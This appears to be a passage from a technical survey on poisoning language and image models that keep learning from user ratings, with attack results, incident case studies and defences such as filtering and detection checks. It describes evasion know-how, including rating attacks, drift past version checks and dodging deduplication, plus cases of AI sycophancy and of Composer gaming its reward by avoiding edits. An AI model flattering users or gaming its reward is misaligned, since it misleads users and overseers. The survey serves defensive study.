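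A weight update changes the model for everyone who uses it, so the operator has to judge how widely each lesson should apply. One complaint may call for different changes in different situations, or it may give no reliable basis for any lasting change. For example, if a user asks for shorter answers about recipes, an update that treats this as a general preference may also shorten other people's answers about medication.

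### Poisoning with prompts and ratings alone

Many earlier attacks on preference training assumed an adversary who could write or edit the training examples. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who is an ordinary chatbot user, choosing prompts and clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The model writes every response, so the attacker has to find prompts that sometimes produce the desired falsehood and reward it when it appears.

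Their main experiments used Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a form of preference training that learns from single rated responses, whereas DPO needs pairs. For a prompt x and response y, with f = 1 for a thumbs-up and f = −1 for a thumbs-down, the loss is

ℓ_KTO = 1 − σ( f · β · [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ] ), with r(x, y) = log( p(y | x) / p_ref(y | x) ).

As in DPO, p_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model and β is a constant, set to 0.1 here. z₀ is the average of r over the model's own responses to the prompt, so it measures how far training has moved the model on that prompt. The loss is low for an upvoted response that has gained more probability than this average and for a downvoted response that has gained less.

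If z₀ is held fixed, the gradient is

The gradient of the KTO loss is ∇ℓ_KTO = − f · β · σ(m) · σ(−m) · ∇log p(y | x), where m = f · β · [ r(x, y) − z₀(x) ].

The product σ(m)·σ(−m) is 0.25 when m is 0 and shrinks as m moves away from 0 in either direction. At the start of training the model normally equals its frozen copy, so r is zero for every response. Hillel and colleagues recommend prompts for which r starts near zero, but this can't distinguish good prompts from bad ones. They differ in the last factor, ∇log p(y | x), and in how often each response appears.

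A model with only two possible answers shows why. Let q be the probability of the false answer and s its log-odds, so that q = σ(s). Upvoting the false answer pushes s up in proportion to 1 − q, and downvoting the true answer pushes s up in proportion to q. The false answer appears with probability q and the true one with probability 1 − q, so the average push from one rated response is

q · (1 − q) + (1 − q) · q = 2q(1 − q).

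This is 0.5 when the model gives the false answer half the time, and about 0.02 when it gives it 1% or 99% of the time. A rating therefore has about 25 times as much effect at 50% as at either extreme. At 1%, the attacker rarely sees the false answer and so has little chance to upvote it. When the model already gives it 99% of the time, more upvotes can barely raise its probability. The calculation is a simplification, because in real text lowering the probability of the true answer can also raise the probability of many answers besides the false one.

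Hillel and colleagues checked that prompts could divide a model's answers in this way. Their prompts produced the unwanted content in 43% of GPT-5's responses, 47% of Qwen 2.5-7B's and 68% of Zephyr-7B-beta's. They used GPT-5 only for this check. They trained the two smaller models, and their main results come from Zephyr.

### What ordinary users achieved

Hillel and colleagues first measured what preference training could teach a model if the attacker could put examples directly into the training set. They then repeated the attack with the access of an ordinary user. The standard dataset had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned. In the multiple-choice tests, the model chose between a true and a false answer. In the open-ended tests, it wrote its own, and GPT-4o judged whether the answer reflected the poison.

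| Attacker's access | What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | False statements | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and ratings | Facts about invented animals | 51–65% (5% before) | No effect |
| Prompts and ratings | False financial news | 80.7% (34% before) | No effect |
| Prompts and ratings | Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

The first row is an upper bound and doesn't measure what a chatbot user could do. With ordinary access, the invented facts hardly affected what the model wrote. Open-ended answers about the animals and the financial news returned to normal with datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% of the examples were poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of answers contained the planted material.

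The attack certainly changed the model, raising the rate at which it chose the false statement from 5% to 51%, but guessing between two answers would also produce a rate of about 51%. The model may therefore have been choosing at random rather than treating the invented animal as real. Training settings may also explain some of the gap between the two kinds of test, since the models in the open-ended tests trained with one-fifth the step size and went through the data three times instead of once. Souly and colleagues found that step size can matter a great deal in fine-tuning.

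Insecure code was the most worrying result because it appeared in 60% of the programs the model wrote itself. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can strengthen a model's existing behavior more easily than they can introduce a new fact. The insecure setting they planted is a common programming shortcut, so the model had probably seen it often in pretraining. Guo and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the broad effects of their reinforcement-learning backdoor.

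For the false financial news, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the multiple-choice rate was still 73%. Hillel and colleagues think that ordinary feedback does little to counteract the poison because the feedback is about other subjects. This agrees with the earlier suggestion that honest data counteracts poison mainly when both are about the same subject. Clean feedback could have a quite different effect if many honest users also discussed the poisoned subject.

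With DPO instead of KTO, the figures for the invented animals were 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended ones, though it is unclear from the wording whether the 11% is a rate or an increase. These effects are much smaller than KTO's, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. The attack therefore isn't limited to one loss, but the choice of loss may make a large difference.

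Hillel and colleagues tested this in a simulated pipeline. They generated the logs with scripts, mixed them with a public preference dataset and trained on the combined data. The feedback did not come from real users, and no operator filtered it. Even in the most diluted test, about 1% of the examples were poisoned, whereas one user's 200 ratings would make up only 0.02% of a million ratings.

### Other ways in which live updating helps an adversary

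Live updating lets an adversary attack a model without privileged access, an advantage that Hillel and colleagues support with measurements. The other advantages it gives an adversary are supported mostly by argument.

An adversary can watch what each update does and adjust. Someone who plants pages for a pretraining corpus may wait a year to find out whether they worked. With a new model every five hours, the same person could make more than 30 attempts in a week, keeping what worked. The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study prepared one set of feedback for one training run, so the results do not measure the advantage of repeated attempts. That advantage may be smaller than it sounds, because the effect of a few ratings is hard to see among millions of others, and operators often run several versions at once without telling users which one they have.

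Shorter intervals also leave fewer honest examples in each update and less time to inspect them. In Cursor's simplified reward, suppose honest programmers accept an unsafe suggestion 20% of the time, so that training suppresses it. If dishonest accounts that always accept the suggestion contribute a share a of the reactions to it, the overall acceptance rate is 0.2·(1 − a) + a, which exceeds 25% once a is above 6.25%. Reaching that share could require many accounts for a common suggestion. For a suggestion that appears only with an obscure programming library, two hours of traffic might include just 30 honest reactions, and three dishonest ones would be enough.

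This example assumes that the model tracks the acceptance rate exactly after every update, and Cursor's real reward is more complicated. Frequent updates can still use a lot of data. Tab receives about 33 million requests in two hours, and Jackson and colleagues report that Composer needs large batches because its signal is noisy. Frequent updates more clearly limit the time for inspection, since no team could read billions of tokens in five hours.

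Many accounts can also act together. The KTO loss contains a prompt, a response and a rating, but nothing that identifies the rater. Two hundred ratings from one account therefore have the same effect as one rating from each of two hundred accounts, but an operator is less likely to notice the ratings when they are spread across accounts. Limits on each contributor's influence can help only if the operator can tell which accounts belong to the same person. The 3% limit in Meta's selection step applies to characters rather than contributors, to keep popular characters from dominating the data. No experiment described here tested coordinated accounts against a live language model.

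Full evaluation before every release is slow. Meta compared each new version with the old one for seven days on randomly chosen groups of users. If Cursor did the same with Composer, more than 30 newer versions could be ready before the first test ended, so it relies on automatic test suites instead. General suites can easily miss targeted poisoning. In Hillel and colleagues' privileged experiment, the score on a short general-knowledge benchmark was 63.2% before the attack and 62.9% after it. The ordinary-user attacks on facts caused no meaningful decline either.

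### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from its conversations. Some users sent it inflammatory messages, and it began to post racist and sexist ones. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours and more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack by some users.

Tay is probably the best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is weak evidence about weight updates. Many of its offensive posts came from a function that repeated whatever a user told it to say. Microsoft has not made clear whether this function was built in, which would have required no learning, or was learned behaviour. Other posts, including one that denied the Holocaust, did not depend on that function, but they could have come from recent messages in the conversation or from the original training data. The case is better evidence of how quickly a group can organise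 against a public chatbot.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A failure that involved no attack is better documented. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the existing reward signals, along with other changes involving memory and newer data. OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The effect of such a combination is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering response 2 points below a frank one, while users' ratings score it 3 points above. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, flattery comes out behind:

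0.8 · (−2) + 0.2 · 3 = −1.

With equal weights the difference is +0.5, so training now encourages flattery, even though neither signal's ranking has changed. OpenAI has not published the weights it gave its signals, and it described its explanation as an early assessment.

Reviewers had several chances to stop the update. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. Users who prefer flattery will approve of a model that has learned to flatter, so evaluating a model with the same kind of feedback used to train it gives little independent protection.

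By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The incident shows that ratings can help shift a major product in a direction its developer doesn't want, despite a fairly extensive review. It doesn't show how many dishonest ratings an adversary would need to do the same, because the ratings came from ordinary users who presumably meant them.

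### Frequent updates as a defence

Frequent updates can also help the operator. When someone finds a new way to make a model break its rules, an operator who trains every few hours can include examples of it in the next update. An operator who trains twice a year may have to rely on filters or changed instructions until the next training run.

In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with a system for continual learning as a service. They gave Qwen3-8B 100 scenarios in which it had to follow several complex rules while another model tried to talk it into breaking them. The attacking model adapted its messages as the defending model improved. The researchers divided the scenarios into five groups of 20, presented them in order and updated a small set of added weights along the way.

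Before any updates, the defending model followed its rules in 27.2% of cases. Updating its weights raised this to 75.2% with the best training method, which also learned from written feedback, and to 43.9% and 49.0% with two standard reinforcement-learning methods. Placing earlier examples in the prompt without changing the weights did not help in this test, and the model followed its rules in 24.1% of cases.

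The 75.2% is an average over all five groups, and the model had trained on those same scenarios. Its performance on groups it had not yet trained on is a better guide to new attacks, and averaged 61.2% with the best method and 28.3% with examples in the prompt. That is still a large improvement from very little data, but it comes from one small model and one kind of task.

However, the attacker in these experiments controlled only the messages. A separate program awarded the reward after checking whether the model had followed its rules, so the attacker could not reward a bad response. Hillel and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the attacker supplied the reward. Fallah and colleagues did not test whether an adversary could poison their system's updates. They plan to replace the checking program with signals from the environment and from other language models, which an adversary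 might find easier to influence. Their system also keeps each conversation available for up to 50 updates to speed up learning, so a poisoned conversation would be reused in the same way.

Developers already use a similar process to retrain the classifiers that detect attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found that poisoning 1% of the training data in this process could make the classifier block most harmless requests of a chosen kind, or miss most harmful requests containing a backdoor trigger.

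Cursor's experience offers more limited support for frequent updates. During training, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users quickly expose this kind of fault because they want their work done, so each failure serves as a bug report. This is plausible for faults that many honest users encounter, but a backdoor with a rare trigger might affect nobody who would report it.

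An operator can recover from a bad update without frequent training if it has kept the earlier weights. OpenAI's major updates came months apart, but it restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day by going back to its old weights. Frequent training helps more against a new attack that also works on every earlier version, because restoring old weights would not stop it.

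## How manipulation accumulates over many updates

When a model keeps learning after release, clean data can repair earlier damage, but an adversary also gets repeated chances to add more. Whether the model recovers depends largely on whether the manipulation stops.

### A running estimate under attack

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a service estimates a quantity whose true value is 0. It moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation:

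new estimate = 0.9 · old estimate + 0.1 · observation.

In a simple example, an estimate starts at 0, and each update moves it a tenth of the way toward the new observation. Honest observations all equal 0. One false observation of 10 moves the estimate to 1. Each honest update then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so about 0.12 is left after 20 of them (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12).

Now suppose that a random 5% of all observations are 10 units off. The average observation is then off by 0.5, and the expected error follows

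new error = 0.9 · old error + 0.1 · 0.5.

It climbs to 0.5 and stays there. At that level each update removes 0.05 of error, and the false observations add 0.05 on average.

Smaller steps don't lower the level at which the expected error settles. If the estimate moved only a hundredth of the way each time, it would still settle at 0.5, but getting there would take about ten times as long. A single false observation would do a tenth of the harm, but clean data would also need ten times as long to undo it.

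### Drift past version-to-version checks

The chat service in the opening section compared each morning's answers with those of the day before. Suppose it scores 90% on 200 fixed questions. That score has a standard error of about two points, so the operators ignore any fall of up to five. An adversary who lowers the service's accuracy by half a point a night will have lowered it by 20 points after 40 nights, but each daily comparison will reflect only half a point of real decline. In general, a check that lets each version differ from the last by up to τ lets the model move by up to T·τ over T updates.

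Comparing every version with the launch version would reveal this drift after about ten nights. But wanted changes also accumulate, since a coding assistant should answer differently once programmers have moved to new libraries. Its operators therefore have to replace the reference version from time to time, and the new reference includes any drift up to that point. A permanent reference works best for questions whose correct answers never change.

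### Attacks on a sequence of tasks

Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, study when a learner can recover from this kind of pressure. In continual learning, batches of data called tasks arrive one after another, and the learner no longer has the earlier ones. Their update rule fits the new batch while keeping the weights near their previous values:

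w_t = the w that minimises { average loss on task t + ½ (w − w_{t−1})ᵀ H_t (w − w_{t−1}) }.

The matrix H_t sets how strongly the rule resists change along each direction in weight space. With a single weight and a squared loss, the rule is a running estimate, and a suitable constant H gives the 0.9 and 0.1 used in the example.

The attacker and defender play a game at every task. The attacker knows the current model and data and adds a perturbation δ_t, and the defender chooses H_t:

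min over H_t, max over δ_t, of the excess risk of w_t, subject to E‖δ_t‖² ≤ M.

Excess risk is how much worse the model does, over all tasks so far, than the best single model would. M is the poisoning budget per attack. Hu and Duan class attacks by three properties:

- An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned tasks grows in proportion to the total T, and infrequent if it stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts.
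- It is unbounded if M grows at least in proportion to T, and bounded if M grows more slowly.
- It is shifted if the perturbation changes the mean of the data, and non-shifted if it averages zero and only adds noise.

They ask whether the excess risk goes to zero as tasks accumulate, and get four results:

| Frequency | Size | Effect on the mean | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No guarantee of convergence |
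| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No guarantee of convergence |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Convergence, with a check between tasks |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Convergence, faster with a tailored defence |

### Why a steady shift looks like genuine change

The proof of the first result uses one weight with true value w*. Every task supplies w* plus some noise, and the adversary adds the same Δ each time. If the rule keeps a fraction c_t of the old weight at task t, the average error after T tasks is

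m_T = Δ + (c₁ · c₂ · … · c_T) · (m₀ − Δ),

where m₀ is the error at the start. The defender controls only the fractions c_t. If their product shrinks to zero, the error tends to Δ. If it doesn't, part of the initial error remains for good, even when nobody attacks. So any setting that lets honest data correct the model also lets the poison in.

Other update rules face the same difficulty. A learner whose every observation is shifted by Δ receives the same data as it would if nobody were attacking and the true value were w* + Δ. Any method that ignored the shift under attack would also ignore it, wrongly, when the true value was w* + Δ. In a chat service, for example, ratings may start to favour shorter answers because users' preferences have changed or because a group of accounts is being used to fake that change. If the ratings are identical in both cases, analysing them cannot show which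 happened. The operator needs outside evidence, such as judgements from people it trusts or proof that the accounts belong to different users.

This argument is strongest when the adversary poisons every observation. If only 5% of observations are 10 units off, they stand out, and a learner that kept the observations and took their median would hardly be affected. Hu and Duan's definition of a frequent attack includes this milder case, but their proof uses the case where every observation is poisoned. The theorem therefore shows that no regularised rule is safe against every frequent shifted attack, but leaves open which milder attacks a good rule could survive.

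The second result covers noise that averages zero but keeps getting larger. The final weight is a weighted average of all the observations, and averaging T observations divides the noise variance by at most T. If the adversary increases the noise variance in proportion to T, the increase cancels this reduction and the error never vanishes. This matters less for many feedback systems, because feedback such as a thumbs-down is bounded.

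### Checking one task against the next

When attacks are rare but may be huge, a defender can try to detect and discard them. The obvious sign is a large change in the weights, but Hu and Duan point out that this can happen either when a poisoned task pushes a sound model away from the truth or when a clean task pulls a corrupted model back.

Their task-to-task check combines the last two changes in a way that cancels the influence of the older model. In the running estimate, write y_t for the observation at step t and u_t for the change it causes. Then

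u_t − 0.9 · u_{t−1} = 0.1 · (y_t − y_{t−1}),

whatever the estimate was beforehand. Dividing by 0.1 gives the difference between the two latest observations, and in this simple case the size of that difference is the detection score. With many weights, the check uses matrices to do the same within the directions that both tasks inform. If the score is much higher than its recent average, the learner discards both updates, because it can't tell which of the two tasks was poisoned, and returns to the model before them.

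The check removes the confusion caused by a corrupted history, but it can't stop slow drift, because the formula gives a score near zero when a shift grows a little with every task. It also misses two tasks poisoned by the same shift, which give a score near zero too.

The convergence guarantee applies when a small number of attacks, K, occur among many tasks, T. The formal detection threshold rises with √T to avoid false alarms, so an undetected attack can be about that large. Each task has a weight of only about 1/T in the final model, so K such attacks can move it by about K/√T. The bound on the squared error is therefore proportional to K²/T. With ten attacks, going from 100 tasks to 10,000 lowers this bound a hundredfold.

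Hu and Duan tested the check on image classifiers. They divided 50,000 training images into 100 tasks and poisoned ten of the tasks. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures, they froze a pretrained network and trained only a final linear layer. On CIFAR-10, a similar set with fewer classes, they trained a small network from scratch. The check found every attack in both tests, and on CIFAR-100 the classifier ended up about as accurate as an unattacked one. Test accuracy on CIFAR-100 stayed fairly stable while the detection score jumped, so accuracy alone gave little warning of the attacks.

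On CIFAR-100, however, the attack added 10 to each of the 768 numbers describing every image in a poisoned task. A simple check on the average of those numbers would probably have caught this attack too. A test with ten poisoned tasks out of 100 also can't show whether attacks are "infrequent" in the theorem's sense, because that depends on what happens as training continues.

### Limiting the effect of targeted noise

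If nearly every task is poisoned, discarding the suspicious ones leaves almost nothing to learn from. The fourth result covers this case, provided that the noise averages zero and its size is limited. Such noise eventually cancels out, but a well-informed adversary can slow this down by concentrating all the allowed noise in the direction where the model is most sensitive, typically one that the clean data constrains only weakly.

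The defence makes the most exposed directions more resistant to change until the adversary gains equally little from any of them. It can't freeze them completely, because old errors there would then remain. In the special case that Hu and Duan solve exactly, the error bound shrinks in proportion to 1/T both with this defence and with elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a standard method that protects weights important to earlier tasks. "Faster" in the table therefore means a smaller constant. The improvement is greatest when a few directions have much less honest data than the rest.

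In a simulation with eight weights and ten tasks, the error fell faster with the defence than with EWC. The defence also reduced the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 when every task was poisoned. A third method, iCaRL, keeps a few examples from earlier tasks and mixes them into later training. It did better than EWC against rare shifts, because the clean examples limited the model's drift, but significantly worse against constant targeted noise. An operator who tests defences against only one of these attacks could therefore choose one that works poorly against the other.

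### How far the theorems reach

The negative result carries over to large generative models more easily than the positive ones, because a consistent lie can produce the same data as a real change regardless of the kind of model. The convergence guarantees assume linear regression, one true set of weights shared by all tasks, and an adversary who alters only the labels. Hu and Duan argue that large networks behave roughly like linear models when training moves their weights very little, but they leave the extension to large networks for future work.

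Storage is another obstacle. The full check stores about 3p² numbers for a model with p weights, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ for a model with 8 billion weights. An approximation that stores only a few numbers per weight avoids this problem and worked on the small CIFAR-10 network.

The guarantees also concern overall performance. In the linear setting, the weights converge to their true values, which rules out a backdoor. But a large network can reach nearly the same average loss with many different weights, so a proof that its average loss recovers would not rule out a backdoor.

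The update rule resembles the penalty in preference training for moving too far from a starting model. If an operator makes the latest release the starting model for each round, the penalty limits each step but not the total distance, as with the version-to-version check. Keeping the original model as the starting point would limit the total distance, but it would also resist wanted changes. These conclusions follow from the form of the penalty, and Hu and Duan did not test them.

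### A certificate against an adversary who adapts

Certificates for fixed datasets assume that the adversary chooses all the poisoned samples before training. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an adversary who watches every update and chooses the next poisoned sample accordingly. At each step, with fixed probability ε, the learner receives the adversary's sample instead of an honest one. The adversary wants to maximise the average damage over a very long run.

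The number of possible strategies is infinite, but one inequality covers them all. Let θ be the current weights, z the adversary's sample and θ′ the weights after the next update, and choose any function λ of the weights. Then

long-run average damage ≤ max over θ and z of { damage(θ) + E[λ(θ′)] − λ(θ) }.

Adding up the expression in braces over T steps cancels all the λ terms except the first and last. If the expression is at most C in every situation, the total damage is at most C·T plus a remainder that doesn't grow with T, so the long-run average damage per step is at most C.

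For the running estimate, let the damage be the squared error, and let the adversary's observations be at most 10 units from the truth, again with ε at 5%. Let λ(e) = (e² + 0.9·|e|)/0.19, where e is the current error, so that λ(0) = 0 and λ(1) = 10. From an error of 0 there is no damage yet, but a poisoned update would take the error to 1, so λ rises by 0.05 · 10 = 0.5 on average. From an error of 1 the damage is 1, and λ falls by at least 0.5 on average. The damage plus the average change in λ is at most 0.5 in both cases, and also for every other error, so no strategy can push the average squared error above 0.5. Always being 10 units off in the same direction reaches exactly 0.5, so adapting gains the adversary nothing in this example.

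Finding a good λ is much harder for a realistic model. Bose and colleagues use quadratic functions to find one for estimating averages and for linear classifiers, but the resulting bound may be well above the true worst case. They use the bound to choose training settings that balance ordinary performance against worst-case damage. In tests on pairs of image classes with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of attack always did less damage than the bound. Any valid bound would pass this test, so the result doesn't show how close the bound is to the damage a better attack could do.

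They also report that adding carefully shaped random noise to the updates greatly reduced the error under attack when estimating averages. This is surprising because independent noise can't lower the worst-case squared error of such a simple rule. The noise adds variance, and an adversary who sees the current estimate can do at least as much damage as without it.

Bose and colleagues apply their certificates to preference learning using HelpSteer, a public collection of responses that people have scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A pretrained language model called BERT turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and a linear reward model learns to predict the score from them. The certificates differed considerably between training settings, so a poor choice of step size or penalty can leave a reward model much more exposed to manipulation. The certificates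 cover only the linear reward model, so they don't bound the effect on an assistant later trained against it. Bose and colleagues leave deep networks to future work.

A long-run average can also hide a short but severe failure, since an adversary who ruins a service for one day a year adds little to the average. Assuming that poisoned samples arrive with a fixed probability also excludes a coordinated burst of ratings on a single night, because the adversary can choose what to send but not when.

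### Training on what users select

In all these models, new data comes from the outside world at every step. Some generators instead learn from their own output. An image service may offer several versions of a picture, let the user pick one, and train the next model on the picks. Meta's use of thumbs-up ratings to choose fine-tuning examples is similar. Ferbach and colleagues showed earlier that honest selection, repeated many times, makes a model produce whatever users like most. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) study what happens if some users work for a competitor.

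Honest users give each image x a reward r(x), malicious users give it a different reward s(x), and a share φ of the users are malicious. Offered n images, a user picks image x_k with probability

(1 − φ) · e^{r(x_k)} / Σⱼ e^{r(x_j)} + φ · e^{s(x_k)} / Σⱼ e^{s(x_j)}.

If users choose among very many images and the next model reproduces the selection perfectly, its probability of producing x becomes

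p_new(x) = p_old(x) · [ (1 − φ) · e^{r(x)} / E(e^r) + φ · e^{s(x)} / E(e^s) ],

where E is the average over the old model's output. Each round multiplies the old probabilities, so a modest preference compounds. As an invented example, suppose a model draws landscapes and portraits equally often, and honest users give landscapes twice the weight e^r of portraits. With no malicious users, the odds of a landscape double every round and exceed 1,000 to 1 after ten rounds. With malicious users who prefer portraits, the formula leads to these outcomes:

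| Malicious share of users | Weight they give portraits, relative to landscapes | Long-run share of landscapes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 to 1 | 100% |
| 40% | 2 to 1 | 80% |
| 20% | 10 to 1 | 69% |

In the first row, the honest majority's preference prevails completely, although the malicious users want the exact opposite. In the last row, there are just as many malicious users, but their stronger preference keeps portraits at nearly a third of the output.

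Wei and Zhang prove a general condition that is sufficient for stability. If the covariance of e^r and e^s is at least zero, meaning that malicious users don't on balance favour what honest users dislike, then honest users' expected reward, measured as the average of e^r, keeps rising towards its maximum. The condition isn't necessary, because the covariance is negative in all three rows of the table and the first still ends well, but there is no guarantee without it.

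Including real data in each training round only partly protects a model from manipulation. It prevents the original images from disappearing, and in Wei and Zhang's bound, the larger the share of real data, the less the reward can fall below its original level. But real data pulls the model towards the original distribution, not towards what users want. In Wei and Zhang's experiments, it brought the mix of images closer to the real one without restoring the users' favourites. That may be enough for an operator who mainly wants to avoid a disaster.

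### Flipping a fifth of the preferences

In the attack that Wei and Zhang test, a competitor learns from its own customers what honest users like, then has malicious users reverse some of those preferences on the rival service. In the experiments, the attacker can reverse 20% of the preference labels. It chooses which labels to reverse to make the covariance as negative as possible, with a penalty for departing too obviously from honest preferences.

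In one experiment, a diffusion model was retrained repeatedly on CIFAR-10. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and a selection step based on a reward model kept 25,000 for the next round. Simulated users ranked the ten object classes from best (10 points) to worst (1 point).

With honest selection, the model drew more and more aeroplanes, the favourite class. When the attacker reversed a random 20% of the labels, the average reward rose slightly and then fluctuated, with large differences between runs. When the attacker chose which labels to reverse, the reward fell round after round, until the model mostly drew classes near the bottom of the ranking. The same happened on CIFAR-100. Image quality hardly changed, so a test of quality alone would not have detected the attack.

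After a single round, the average reward was 6.36 with honest selection and between 5.47 and 5.65 under five versions of the deliberate attack. A model that drew all ten classes equally often would score 5.5, so the attack roughly cancelled one round of honest selection. Wei and Zhang describe simple rules for choosing labels as weaker than the optimised method, but they did about as well here, so an attacker may not need much computing power.

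The invented portrait example suggests that 20% of users with merely opposite tastes could lose to the honest majority, but altering 20% of labels was enough in this experiment. One possible reason is that the labels affect selection through a reward model, so altered labels can change how it scores every image, including those that no malicious user has seen. The attacker also had two advantages in the experiment, since it knew what share of its reversed labels would take effect and its own customers had the same tastes as the rival's.

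Wei and Zhang see a serious drawback in filtering out unusual preferences. A minority of users with uncommon tastes can look much like a group of hired accounts, so a filter strict enough to remove the attackers may also remove that minority. Because the model trains on its own selected output, content that it stops producing can return only if fresh data supplies it.

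## Filtering and tracing the data

Developers can try to remove poisoned data before training, but filters also remove some legitimate material, and on a large corpus even a low error rate affects many documents.

### What a filter's mistakes cost

A filter's true positive rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. Suppose a corpus of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, and a filter has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. The filter flags 225 poisoned documents and about 10 million clean ones, so about one in 44,000 flagged documents is poisoned. Checking every flagged document by hand, at a minute each, would take one person more than 80 working years.

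The developer can instead delete everything the filter flags. Deleting 1% of a corpus does little harm if the deletions are spread evenly. But filters tend to flag unusual data, so the deletions could come mostly from a minority dialect or an obscure subject.

In this example 25 poisoned documents remain, well below the 100 at which Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed. But an adversary who expects the filter can plant 2,500 documents so that 250 get through. A filter multiplies the number the adversary has to plant by 1/(1 − true positive rate), which helps only if planting more is difficult. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026), removing 99% of the poison from a speech classifier's training data still left 54 poisoned recordings, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack success rate rise sharply.

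### Source records, hashes and duplicates

The defences that take the least effort do not examine a document's content. File hashes detect only changes made after a document was first collected. A source record lists where and when the developer obtained each document. Source records are most useful after somebody has identified a bad supplier or website and the developer wants to remove everything else that came from it.

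In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the Common Crawl archive for the output of tools that opponents of AI use against web crawlers. They found 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Pages from one of the tools had also entered FineWeb, a released pretraining dataset. A developer with source records could now delete all of these. But website owners can also forward crawlers' requests to Poison Fountain, one of these tools, which generates faulty code and text. An archive would then record the faulty page under an ordinary site's address. The service generates new content for each request, so a list of known bad hashes would rarely catch these pages either.

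Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. A common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of a few words and compares the sets of runs:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Two documents that each have 100 runs and share 80 of them have J = 80/120 ≈ 0.67. Comparing every pair in a large corpus is infeasible, so curators usually use MinHash, which estimates J from short signatures. Deduplication catches an adversary who posts the same text a thousand times, but the adversary can evade it by varying the text. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, and 98% were unique. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents would probably also pass deduplication, because they shared little except the trigger.

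Curators also apply quality rules, which mostly check form. Three annotators found invented facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of a sample of Poison Fountain's code. Yet 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed the public filtering rules used for StarCoder2, a code model, compared with 95.0% of unfiltered code from GitHub. A trivial change in punctuation raised the pass rate for one crawler trap's text from 16.4% to 91.9%. These figures measure what reaches a corpus, not whether training on it makes a model write worse code.

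### Word counts, judges and paraphrasing

A word-frequency test compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset. For each word w it computes

ratio(w) = f_suspect(w) / ( f_reference(w) + λ/N ),

where f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, N is the size of the reference dataset and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The test removes every sample containing a word whose ratio exceeds a threshold. This is a good way to find a made-up trigger. It would do worse on the cooking assistant that rhymes about cast-iron pans, because "iron" is an ordinary word in recipes and rhyming has no word of its own.

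A language model can screen each sample, following instructions about what to look for. It can detect a suspicious idea expressed in ordinary words, but it may be unreliable at checking facts. Zhang and colleagues gave six language models the criteria their annotators had used to label Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, while the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.92.

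In paraphrasing, another model rewrites every sample, with no attempt to detect which ones were manipulated. Because this keeps the meaning and changes the words, it should destroy a trigger made of odd characters, but it can't be expected to remove a falsehood, which is part of the meaning. That is presumably why most planted claims remained when Graf and colleagues simulated a developer who rewrites web text.

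These filters can do very well against overt poison. Draganov and colleagues tried them on earlier attacks before turning to their own, with these results:

| Poison | Word-frequency test: poison removed | Judge: poison removed | Judge: clean data removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an odd trigger word | 100% | 100% | 6.0% |
| Facts that induce a dictator's persona | 100% | 100% | 0.07% |
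| Examples about one country's dishes | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Quiz answers encoded in innocent wording | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The word-frequency test removed no clean data in any of its three trials. But only the filters in the first row worked without special knowledge of the attack. In the other rows, the judge was given a description of the attack and, for the encoded answers, the code as well.

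### Outliers among representations

A neural network converts each sample into a list of numbers, called its representation, and similar samples usually get similar numbers. If poisoned samples share something unusual, they may lie apart from the rest. The spectral-signature method, from 2018, scores sample i by

s_i = ( (h_i − μ) · v )²,

where h_i is its representation, μ is the average representation and v is the top singular direction, the direction of length 1 along which the centred representations vary most. The defender deletes the samples with the highest scores.

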